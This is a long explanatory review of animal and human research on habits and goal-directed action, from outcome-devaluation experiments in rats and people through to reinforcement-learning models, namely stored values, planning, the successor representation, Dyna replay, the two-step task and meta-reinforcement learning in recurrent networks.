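Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern with thirst. For six days their rats alternated between having water freely available and going without it for 22.5 hours. Some rats tasted a sweet drink only on the days without water, and others only on the days with it. All of them then learned to press a lever for the drink while they weren't thirsty. The experimenters next made half of each group thirsty and tested all the rats in extinction. Thirst increased pressing only in the rats that had already tasted the drink while thirsty. In a later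 session the lever delivered the drink again, and both thirsty groups pressed a lot. The drink was therefore just as rewarding to the thirsty rats that hadn't tasted it in that state before, but they hadn't known it would be during the extinction test.

Thirst, or the earlier tasting, might have made some rats more excitable in general. To rule this out, the experimenters trained another set of rats to press two levers, each for a different drink. Each rat had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not. When tested thirsty, the rats favoured the lever for the drink they had tasted while thirsty, a preference that general excitement can't explain.

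Illness can work the same way. Balleine and Dickinson gave rats a single injection of lithium chloride after one session of pressing for sucrose. The rats pressed less in extinction only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest that the illness leaves a hidden association with the taste, and that when the rat next drinks the sucrose, it discovers that the sucrose has become disgusting. This helps to explain Adams and Dickinson's success in 1981. They paired food and illness several times, so their rats tasted the food again after the first illness.

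Robert Rescorla then found a counterexample. He used rats that had worked for two foods, pressing a lever for one and pulling a chain for the other. After becoming ill once from eating one of the foods, the rats performed the action for that food less, even though they never tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the layout of the chamber explained the difference. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, a rat pressed the lever and then pushed open a flap to reach the tray, and flap-opening did change without the rat tasting the food again. Rescorla's chambers had no flap, so pressing or pulling was the last thing the rat did before eating.

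To test this, they taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose, half of the rats received lithium chloride immediately and half received it six hours later, too late to make them dislike the taste. In extinction the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected immediately and some then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

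*Incentive learning* therefore seems to govern actions some way from the food, while a faster process governs actions right next to it. Balleine and colleagues think the faster process is Pavlovian, meaning it depends on what signals the food, not on what the action causes.

An experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013 shows how fast such a process can be. The forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts it with the lever-press results. Rats that had never lacked salt saw a small metal stick come out of the wall for eight seconds, and then a device squirted extremely salty water into their mouths. They learned to dread the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that made them crave salt strongly. The next time the stick came out, the rats ran to it and gnawed it, although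 they had never tasted salt while craving it and no salty water came this time.

The post suggests that the difference is how soon the outcome follows. The salty water came as soon as the stick withdrew, whereas a rat that presses a lever must then walk to the tray and open the flap. Whatever the reason, the salt experiment shows that an immediate change in behaviour isn't enough to establish that an action is goal-directed. The rats revalued what the stick signalled, but gnawing it had never produced salt.

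### Belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson (1990) proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal's action is goal-directed. The animal must act because it has learned that the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and because it currently wants that outcome (the desire criterion). *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) uses the same criteria to explain when devaluation should change an action.

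A hungry chick that runs to a bowl of food may not meet the belief criterion, even though it seems to know that running will get it there. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger tested this with a bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick at twice the speed. Running towards the bowl drove it further away, so a chick could reach it only by running away from it. The chicks kept running towards the bowl. They clearly wanted the food, but their approach didn't depend on what approaching did to the bowl.

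Contingency degradation tests belief, because it changes only the effect of the action and leaves the outcome just as desirable. Devaluation in extinction tests both criteria together. The rat has to combine its knowledge that pressing yields sucrose with its knowledge that sucrose is now disgusting, though it has never experienced the two together. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the rat's pressing is goal-directed, but a failure doesn't show which part was missing.

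Incentive learning makes a failure even harder to interpret. A rat that is trained hungry and tested full may press because it expects pellets and still values them as much as it did when it was hungry. This rat meets both criteria, even though its desire is out of date. It would look like a rat with a habit until the experimenter let it eat a few pellets while full.

### Overtrained people

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported the first evidence that extra training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, each paired with a different abstract image. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the task, which no longer delivered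 any snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

The result seemed to bring the human evidence into line with Adams's 1982 experiments on rats, and researchers hoped to use similar tasks to study addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. But de Wit and colleagues made five attempts between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by training people for longer, and all five failed:

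| Task | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal, in the same people |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average |

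In the first experiment, the experimenters devalued one of the shocks by disconnecting its electrodes. People's responses to the signal for that shock fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the shock they still had to avoid, and extra training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training. The difference between its three groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least.

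The two snack experiments matter most, because they closely copied the procedure that had worked in 2009 and tested more people. Both gave moderate evidence that training made no difference. However, they reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more food, while the original participants heard this only on the first day, which for the three-day group was two days before the test. The original participants were also in a scanner, where the noise and stress might encourage habits.

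In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) ran the task in several laboratories to try to settle the question. Longer training again had no effect on average. A later replication tested 123 people in a scanner, which answers the objection about noise and stress, and also found no effect.

When Pool and colleagues looked at individuals, however, they found two groups. About a third of the participants clearly pressed less for the devalued snack, while the other two thirds, hidden by the average, pressed about equally for both. The researchers suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day of training is enough for most people, and that two more days therefore add little. People who scored high on worry and other emotional signs of chronic stress were also less sensitive to the devaluation.

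The null result could therefore mean that three days of training are too few to produce a habit that the test can detect, or that one day is already enough. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to know whether the people who kept pressing were acting out of habit.

### Persistence without habit

Watson and colleagues identify the basic weakness of the test. A difference between two response rates is direct evidence of goal-directed control, but the only evidence of habit is the absence of that difference. An experiment can miss a real difference if it has too few subjects or if the researchers count responses too far into the extinction session. The difference may also be absent because a subject is confused, has forgotten which action earned which outcome, or is trying things out now that the rewards have stopped.

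People also have other reasons to keep pressing. A participant who has just eaten a bowl of crisps knows they won't have to eat the next one they earn. They may be collecting snacks for later, trying to score well, or pressing because the only alternative is to sit still. The test would count all of this as habit, even though it is goal-directed.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried to remove these reasons by replacing snacks with money. Their 107 participants earned gold bars and diamonds, which both increased their final payment. After one or three days of training, participants read a message announcing a crisis in which one of the two would now reduce their money, so they had no reason to stock up on it.

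The amount of training again made no significant difference to sensitivity, but most people were now sensitive to devaluation. The method that had split Pool and colleagues' participants classed 71 people as sensitive and 36 as insensitive, and even the insensitive group tended to press less for the devalued item. The sensitive group included 31 of the 55 people with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days. If one day were enough to produce strong habits, most of the one-day group should have been insensitive, and further training shouldn't have made people more sensitive.

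The researchers also reanalysed the data from the multi-laboratory study and the scanner replication. In both, people who still liked the devalued snack tended to change their pressing less, which is consistent with their still pressing to get the food. But the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so differences in liking leave most of the variation unexplained. Liking ratings are noisy, which would weaken the correlations, but the data don't rule out that some of these people were pressing out of habit.

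One weakness of the new experiment is that the announcement about money may have prompted people to think about outcomes and override habits they did have, since it is easier to act on than a vague feeling of fullness. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the tasks that do show stronger habits after more training also use explicit instructions. They didn't include a group that trained in the same laboratory and then ate one of two snacks, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

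They also found a fault in how the earlier studies sorted people. Those studies used subtraction to measure how much pressing for the devalued outcome fell compared with pressing for the other one. Someone who pressed slowly throughout training and then stopped pressing for the devalued outcome altogether would show only a small fall and could end up in the insensitive group, even though the devaluation index would give that person a perfect score of 1.

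Contingency degradation has a similar problem in people. Molinero and colleagues trained students for three days on tasks in which a key press in any second earned coins with a probability of 0.6 and waiting earned nothing. In the test, a press still paid with a probability of 0.6, but waiting paid with a probability of 0.9. ΔP fell from 0.6 to −0.3, so pressing now reduced the students' earnings on average. In the first experiment, one signal had 24 two-minute training blocks and another had six. The students cut their pressing equally for both, from roughly 0.9 presses a second to just under 0.4.

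An unplanned comparison in that experiment, using only each student's first test, suggested that the students persisted more with the heavily trained signal. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 147 students, specifying this comparison in advance, and the difference did not reappear. In all three of their experiments, the students who kept pressing tended to be those who had not noticed the change and still thought that pressing helped. Given that belief, pressing was a sensible way to get coins.

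These results make it risky to diagnose habit from persistence alone, including in patients. Several studies have found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for devalued outcomes, which researchers have often taken as a sign of excessive habit. De Wit and colleagues point out that weaker goal-directed control would produce the same behaviour. Healthy people may form equally strong habits but override them more easily.

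Evidence for the other side comes from brain studies. Tricomi and colleagues found that activity in the posterior putamen, a region that researchers link to habits, increased as people repeated the key presses. However, de Wit and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether this increase was related to how people behaved after devaluation. They also cite a study that used a task like the coin experiment, in which people had to hold back responses for devalued outcomes. People with stronger estimated connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, did worse on this task.

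Some researchers think the training is still too short. People in a diary study took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit (range 18 to 254). *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) argues that laboratory experiments compress practice into a few long sessions in an unfamiliar place, whereas real habits form over weeks or months in familiar ones.

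Other researchers have looked for habits by giving people less time to think. In a test by Hardwick and colleagues, described by Molinero and colleagues, people practised which key went with which picture and then had to learn new keys for some of the pictures. Extra practice made people press the old keys by mistake more often, but only when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare. Because this test changes the correct response and not the outcome's value, it shows that an old response persists, but not that the person ignores outcomes. Luque and colleagues used devaluation. After three days of training, people chose correctly, but under time pressure extra training made them slower to switch away from the practised response. The slowing disappeared when they had four seconds to answer.

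*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were biased towards the set they had practised most when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone at two and a half to three seconds. A person can therefore have a habit and also know what the action will bring about, and which one controls the response depends partly on how long the person has to choose. An untimed devaluation test gives people time to override a habit, so passing it doesn't show that they never formed one.

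## What different kinds of learner predict: stored values, planning and predictive maps

The lever-press experiments separated habits from goal-directed actions, but they didn't explain why a brain would have two ways of controlling the same action, or which should prevail when they conflict. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) used reinforcement learning theory to address both questions. They identified habit with model-free learning and goal-directed control with model-based learning. Both are explicit procedures, so we can calculate what each would do in a revaluation test.

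Suppose an agent can go left or right from a starting place. Left leads to room A, whose only exit leads to X, which is worth 10 points. Right leads to room B, whose only exit leads to Y, which is worth 4. The rooms themselves are worth nothing. Once the agent reliably goes left, the experimenter makes one of three changes, each time with a freshly trained agent:

- X falls to 1 point. The experimenter places the agent at X, where it receives the new reward without having walked there.
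- A and B swap exits, so that A now leads to Y and B leads to X. The experimenter places the agent in each room and lets it walk out.
- The door from A to X no longer opens. The experimenter places the agent in A and lets it try the door.

After any of these changes, the best first move is to the right. The experimenter returns the agent to the start and records which way it goes.

### Stored values

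A model-free learner keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, and corrects that value whenever it takes the action. Carvalho and colleagues give the rule for Q-learning, the standard method of this kind:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

s′ is the state the agent arrives in, and R(s′) is the reward there. The max term is the highest value the agent has stored for any action a′ it could take next, and it serves as an estimate of all the reward still to come. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but setting it to 1 keeps the example simple. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent just found and what it expected. The learning rate η is the share of that error the agent corrects in each update.

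Suppose η is 0.5 and all the values start at zero. On the first run to the left, the agent reaches A and finds no reward, so the value of going left stays at 0. It then walks from A to X and gets 10 points, which raises the value of leaving A to 5. On the second run, the agent reaches A again, and because leaving A now has a value of 5, the value of going left rises to 2.5. On the third run it rises to 5, and with more practice it settles at 10. The value of going right settles at 4 in the same way.

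By then the agent has stored a value of 10 for going left, but it has no record that the points come from X. Placing the agent at X doesn't change that value, because the rule updates an action's value only when the agent takes that action. When the agent returns to the start, it goes left.

If the agent received the outcome during the test, it would go left four times before the value of going left fell below 4, and would then go right.

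### Planning with a model

A model-based learner, or planner, learns the transition function T and the reward function R, and works out the value of each action when it has to choose. In the notation used here, Daw and colleagues' planning equation is:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that could follow the action, weighting each one by its probability. The max term represents the assumption that the agent will choose the best action available in s′. At a final state such as X, the calculation stops and the value is the reward R(X).

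To evaluate going left, the planner predicts that left leads to A, that A leads to X, and that X is worth 10. When X falls to 1, the planner changes one number in its model, and the same calculation gives 1 for left and 4 for right. After the exits swap, it gets 4 for left and 10 for right. With the door shut, left leads to a dead end and is worth nothing. The planner goes right in all three tests.

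This flexibility takes a lot of computation. An agent with four possible moves at each place that looks ten moves ahead has more than a million sequences to consider. The planner also needs an accurate model, as do deep-learning agents that learn their own models. If the agent never finds out that the exits have swapped, planning gives it the same wrong answer as the stored values.

### Which system controls the action

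Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has both systems and relies on the one whose estimates are less uncertain. In their simulations, each system estimates a range of possible values for every action, and a wider range means more uncertainty. The choice is based on the value from the system with the narrower range.

Early in training, this favours the planner. A single discovery about X immediately changes the planner's estimate of every action that leads there, whereas stored values take several runs to reflect it. After long training the stored values are accurate too, but each further step of the planner's search still adds some error. Stored values therefore come to control actions far from the reward.

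This explains why Adams's rats stopped reacting to devaluation after earning 500 pellets. It also explains two exceptions. Going to the food tray remains sensitive to devaluation after long training because it is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever, so the planner has less searching to do. Rats that learn two actions for two foods, like Colwill and Rescorla's, remain sensitive because their experience is spread over more states and actions. The planner makes better use of this limited experience, so its predictions stay more certain.

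Brain damage provides evidence that the systems are separate. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which Daw and colleagues associate with stored values, stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to it even after moderate training. Either system seems able to control the lever press when the other is not working.

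The theory also gives a different explanation of incentive learning. Balleine and Dickinson thought that a rat in a new state learns what a food is now worth by tasting it. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the food makes the planner's existing estimate of its value more certain, which allows planning to control behaviour in place of the stored values. If so, rats without a working stored-value system shouldn't need to taste the food, whereas the standard explanation predicts that they still would. An experiment could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

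The human studies are harder to reconcile with the theory, because longer training repeatedly failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. People who have read the instructions may start with an accurate model, which would keep the planner's estimates more certain for longer. This is plausible, but the theory would then need to specify in advance how much training is enough to reduce sensitivity. Daw and colleagues aimed to explain the general pattern in the rat experiments and did not fit their model to exact response rates.

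### The successor representation

Some learners fall between these two. Dayan (1993) introduced one in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to help agents generalise from one state to another. Dayan argued that two states should have similar representations if similar states follow them. A learner can achieve this by storing a prediction of which states it will visit from each starting point. This prediction is called the successor representation, and the learner stores the values of those states separately.

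The prediction is a table M with a row for each state the agent might be in and a column for each state it might visit:

M(s, s′) = the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted by γ

The value of a state is then:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

The learner multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results. This takes one short calculation, however long the route is.

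To choose between two moves from the same place, the learner can keep a row for each move. After training, the rows in the example are:

| First move | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to X | Visits to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Left is worth 1 × 0 for visiting A plus 1 × 10 for visiting X, or 10 in total. Right is worth 4. When the experimenter places the agent at X and it receives only 1 point, the agent updates its stored reward for X. The next time it calculates the value of left, it gets 1, so it goes right. Unlike the planner, it doesn't have to trace the route through A.

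Trouble begins when the route changes. The learner updates its predictions after each step with a rule that Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write as:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

The dot means that the rule updates the whole row. The term 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else, and α is a learning rate. The rule has the same form as the one for stored values, except that the error is in the predicted visits instead of the predicted reward. It has the same weakness, because it corrects a state's row only when the agent leaves that state. An agent that starts in A and walks to Y learns that Y now follows A, but its row for going left from the start still predicts a visit to X.

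The results of the three tests are as follows, with each learner's values for left and right in brackets:

| Change | Best first move | Stored values | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) |
| X falls to 1 | Right | Left (10, 4) | Right (1, 4) | Right (1, 4) |
| A and B swap exits | Right | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) | Right (4, 10) |
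| Door from A to X shut | Right | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) | Right (0, 4) |

Changing the reward is enough to identify a learner that relies on stored values, but identifying one that uses a successor representation requires changing the route. Devaluation experiments therefore can't settle whether rats plan. Adams and Dickinson's rats, which pressed less for a food that had made them ill, could have been using either a model or a successor representation. Russek and colleagues note that most evidence for model-based behaviour in animals and people has come from tests of this kind.

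By Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria, the successor learner has up-to-date desires but can have outdated beliefs about what an action brings. The rat trained hungry and tested full has the opposite problem, an outdated desire.

The learners also recover differently if they are allowed to continue. Suppose the successor learner corrects half of its error on each run. With the door shut, the value of going left falls to 5 after one run and 2.5 after two, so on the third run it goes right. After the exits swap, the value of going left falls to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75. It approaches 4, the value the learner still expects from going right, but never drops below it. Unless the learner sometimes explores, it will keep going left and never discover that going right now leads to 10 points.

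In such a short maze, a learner could pass both route tests by thinking one step ahead, to A or B, and then using the value it has stored for that room, because the experimenter let it learn about the rooms directly. The change has to be further from the first choice to distinguish full planning from one step of foresight. Russek and colleagues gave their simple learner one step of foresight, and it still failed in a larger simulated maze, both when a reward appeared in a new place and when a barrier closed the usual route.

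### Reward changes and route changes in people

The experiment with two sequences of three stimuli, which compared a swap of rewards with a matched swap of transitions, comes from *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017). A planner should reverse its preference between the opening stimuli after either swap, a successor learner only after the reward swap, and a learner with stored values after neither.

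People adjusted to both changes, but more to the swapped rewards than to the swapped transitions. A mixture of planning and stored values wouldn't easily produce this difference, because people who planned on some trials and relied on stored values on others should fail about equally often after each kind of change. Adding a successor representation to the mixture explains why they did better when the rewards were swapped.

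This explanation depends on people having learned both changes equally well. Remembering that two endings have swapped places may be harder than remembering that two amounts of money have. If so, people who plan could do worse after a transition change simply because their models are less accurate. The results are evidence against people using only a successor representation, because such a learner shouldn't have adjusted to the swapped transitions at all. But people might have needed only one step of foresight to adjust, because the changed transition came immediately after the second stimulus and they had seen it directly.

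### Recovering flexibility by replay

A successor learner that walks into a barrier has often already had the experience it needed to avoid it. It has learned that going left leads to A and that the door from A is shut, but it hasn't combined these facts. Russek and colleagues simulated two ways to combine them.

The first is to keep a one-step model as well and recompute the table before each choice. If T holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state, the table is:

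M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

I stands for the agent's current state, T for where it will be after one step, T² for after two, and so on. When the door from A closes, one entry in T changes, and the table recomputed from T no longer predicts that going left leads to X. In Russek and colleagues' simulated maze, the original successor learner headed for the barrier on its first return to the start, while the one that recomputed its table took the detour.

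Even a learner that recomputes its table can choose wrongly, because the probabilities in T depend partly on the maze and partly on what the agent usually does in it. Suppose room B has a second exit that leads to Z, which is worth nothing during training, so the agent learns to leave B by the exit to Y. The experimenter then raises Z to 20 points and places the agent there so that it learns the new value. A planner would now go right and then on to Z. The learner that recomputes its table still predicts that it will leave B by the usual exit, so it expects no visits to Z, values going right at 4, and goes left.

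The successor learner fails here even though only a reward has changed. It passes ordinary devaluation tests only if its usual route after the first move is still the best one. Russek and colleagues call this new test policy revaluation, because the agent needs to change its later choices as well as its first move. What a successor learner picks up during latent learning also depends on how it moved around while exploring. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses such learners to model that effect.

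The second solution is replay, which Richard Sutton introduced in an architecture called Dyna. Between choices, the agent applies its learning rule to stored experiences as if they were happening again. In the version of the example with swapped exits, it might remember going left into A. Its row for A already predicts Y, so the replay moves some of the prediction for going left from X to Y. Remembering going right into B moves some of the prediction for going right from Y to X. With a learning rate of 0.5, one replay of each memory makes both moves worth 7. After a second replay, left is worth 5.5 and right is worth 8.5, so the agent goes right on its first run.

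Russek and colleagues' version, SR-Dyna, replays each memory as though the agent would next take the action that now looks best, instead of the one it actually took. This is how it can learn to use the exit to Z. They compared it with Dyna-Q, which uses replay to update stored values directly:

| Learner | Changed reward | Blocked route | New reward on a neglected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q, too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |
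| Dyna-Q, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Original successor representation | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Table recomputed from a one-step model | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, too little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Planner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

These failures come from how the algorithms work, and Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that prevented them. SR-Dyna can need a lot of replay, though. In the simulation of the neglected route, it replayed 10,000 randomly chosen memories before its first test.

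Three very different learners pass every test in the table, so a pass doesn't show that an agent searched through possible futures when it chose. Limiting when the learners can compute can help tell them apart. If an experimenter shortens the rest period or fills it with a distracting task, SR-Dyna should stay sensitive to reward changes but not to blocked routes, whereas Dyna-Q should lose both sensitivities. Time pressure during the choice should mainly harm the planner, since the other two have already done their computing. The human experiments on habits under time pressure varied only the time allowed for the choice, so they can't show how much people had computed beforehand.

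Brain recordings make replay in animals plausible. While rats rest or sleep, cells in the hippocampus become active in sequences that match routes the rats have taken. Random replay in a computer is much simpler, but both could connect separate experiences without the learner having to travel the whole route again.

### Three learners in a changing maze

de Cothi and colleagues compared all three basic learners with the rats and people in their maze of changing layouts. The rats searched for chocolate milk on a real platform, while the people wore a virtual-reality headset and searched for a hidden gold star. Both had 45 seconds to find the goal on each trial.

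To find out which learner best described the rats and people, the researchers made each simulated learner follow the path that a particular rat or person had taken. Counting how often each learner reached the goal wouldn't have shown this. At every step, they used the learner's values to calculate how likely it was to make the same move. They fitted the learning rate and discount factor to each individual, then compared the learners to see which made the observed path most likely.

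The successor learner fitted best on 70% of human trials and 60% of rat trials, compared with about a third expected by chance. Its advantage held for every individual, and the stored-value learner fitted worst overall. Each learner also chose its own routes in 100 simulations for every rat and person. The successor learner's routes again matched the real ones best, both in general shape and in distance from them.

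The planner reached the goal more often than the other two learners, and on the first five trials of a layout it also outperformed both the rats and the people. Judged by overall success rate alone, it was the best match for the people, but its routes lacked some of the features and mistakes that the people's routes shared with the successor learner's.

The successor learner did well in a maze full of detours, although the original version fails when a route is blocked. At first it made mistakes like those of the learner with stored values, but after a few trials on a layout it began to avoid the dead ends, and most of the data come from after the first encounter with a layout. On some layouts, however, both rats and people took nearly optimal routes on the first trial, which a successor learner with out-of-date predictions would struggle to do.

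People's routes were closest to the planner's on the first five trials of each layout, and closest to the successor learner's on the last five. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people plan when a layout is new and save effort once they have good enough predictions. However, the later trials also began from places that needed longer and more complicated routes, so people may have stopped planning because the routes were too long to work out rather than because they knew the layout. Giving some participants the difficult starting places first would separate the two explanations.

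The comparison also covered only three simple learners. It left out SR-Dyna, which would make fewer early mistakes than the original successor learner and might fit the animals even better. Real rats avoid open spaces and stop to groom, but the models had no reason to do either, and de Cothi and colleagues think this may be why the models fitted rats less well than they fitted people. The results favour a predictive map over the particular planner and stored-value learner in the study, but they don't show how the animals keep such a map up to date.

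### Does acting for a reason require search?

These differences also bear on the philosophical question of whether any of the learners acts for reasons. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, from examples of correct answers, are not. Both learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the outputs help to achieve. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that an agent must be able to model what its possible actions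 would bring about.

A stronger version of Butlin's claim would be that only agents that search forward act for reasons. The planner and the learner with stored values fit this version well. When X loses its value, the planner goes right because it predicts that going left would lead to X and that X is now worth little. The learner with stored values goes left because of a stored number, and nothing in it represents X.

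The successor learner is the difficult case. After the reward change it also goes right, because it predicts that left leads to X, which is now worth little. This seems to be the same reason, reached without any search. A defender of the stronger claim can reply that when the exits swap, the learner goes left as if A still led to X, even though it has found out that A leads to Y. An agent that acts for reasons should be able to use what it knows about the steps in between, and a search would have let it do so.

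But SR-Dyna, given enough rest, chooses correctly after the exits swap, and it doesn't search at the moment of choice either, because it worked out the consequences beforehand. Similarly, a person who studies a timetable in the evening and walks straight to the right platform the next morning still has a reason for going there. If that counts as acting for a reason, then acting for a reason can't require forward search at the time.

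Dyna-Q makes it harder to say what is necessary to pass the test. After enough replay it also goes right, but it chooses using only one stored number for each action. The facts about A and Y helped shape those numbers, but Dyna-Q does not use those facts directly when it chooses. If X then rises to 50 points just before the next choice, with no time for replay, Dyna-Q will still go right when the way to X is through B, but only because it was already going that way. If Y rises instead, Dyna-Q will go the wrong way, whereas SR-Dyna and the planner will both change course. An experimenter can therefore learn more by testing an agent both after a rest and immediately after a change than by checking only whether it eventually passes.

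## The two-step task, and networks that look like planners without a planning module

Devaluation and route-blocking tests yield only a few useful choices per subject, because the subject soon finds out about the change. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that keeps changing what later choices are worth, so that every trial tests whether the first choice takes the change into account. This two-step task became the most popular of its kind.

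Seventeen people played 201 trials each. On every trial they chose between two symbols and then saw one of two coloured screens. There they chose between two more symbols and either won money or didn't. Each of the first symbols led to its own screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%. These probabilities never changed, but the chance of winning with each of the four later symbols drifted between 25% and 75%. Participants knew that each first symbol usually led to one of the screens, but had to find out which.

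Suppose the left symbol leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, the right symbol does the reverse, and each screen is currently worth 0.5. Someone goes left, lands on blue by chance, and wins. A simple model-free learner raises the value of going left, so it becomes more likely to go left again. A model-based learner instead raises the value of the blue screen, say to 0.6. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so this learner becomes more likely to go right.

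The two learners therefore differ only after rare transitions:

| | Common transition | Rare transition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Both tend to repeat the first choice | Model-free repeats, model-based switches |
| Unrewarded | Both tend to switch | Model-free switches, model-based repeats |

People's choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, and the median weight was 39% on planning and 61% on stored values.

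That split depends on the mixture being the right description, and other models now fit people's choices better. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write and revise candidate equations for data from 548 people. The new equations averaged about 221 on a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, compared with 255 for a simplified version of the mixture (lower is better). *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) tries another revision, in which fatigue, estimated from a person's recent lapses, shifts the balance between planning and stored values.

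Because the task changes only rewards, it can't distinguish a planner from an agent that uses a successor representation. The subject also sees the result of every trial, unlike in an extinction test, so it can learn how one trial's result relates to the best choice on the next.

### A network that keeps learning with its weights frozen

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave a simplified version of the task to a recurrent neural network, whose activity at each moment feeds into its activity at the next. The network had 48 memory units and no separate component for predicting the next state or searching through possible moves. At each step it received a code for where it was, along with its previous action and reward, and produced an action and an estimate of future reward.

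This version had no choice at the second stage. Each first action led to its usual place on 80% of trials. One place paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and on each trial there was a 2.5% chance that these payout rates would swap. The researchers trained the network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials with a model-free algorithm, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. Its behaviour showed the model-based pattern, with no sign of the model-free influence that Daw and colleagues had found in people.

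Because the weights are frozen, the network has to use its activity to track which place is giving rewards in the current episode. When a reward arrives, the signals for the reward and the current place together change the pattern of activity. This pattern carries over to the next trial, where the fixed weights turn it into a preference for the action that usually leads to that place. If the place stops giving rewards, their absence pushes the activity towards the opposite preference. The weights therefore implement a learning rule, and what the network learns during the episode is stored in its activity. The researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow learning algorithm has produced a second, faster one.

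Related experiments support this account. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, a similar network performed at chance when it no longer received the reward as an input. In another task, where one of two cues was rewarded at any time, Wang and colleagues found that the network's activity formed separate clusters depending on which cue was rewarded, and jumped from one cluster to the other after a reversal. The brain may learn in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a study of reversal learning in which improvement across sessions relied on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on the activity circulating there.

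A model-free algorithm adjusted every weight in this network, yet the trained network didn't behave like a model-free learner. Knowing an artificial agent's training algorithm therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will pass a revaluation test.

### Sophisticated habits

The model-based pattern does not establish that the network plans. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already shown in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that a learner using only stored values can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in more detail.

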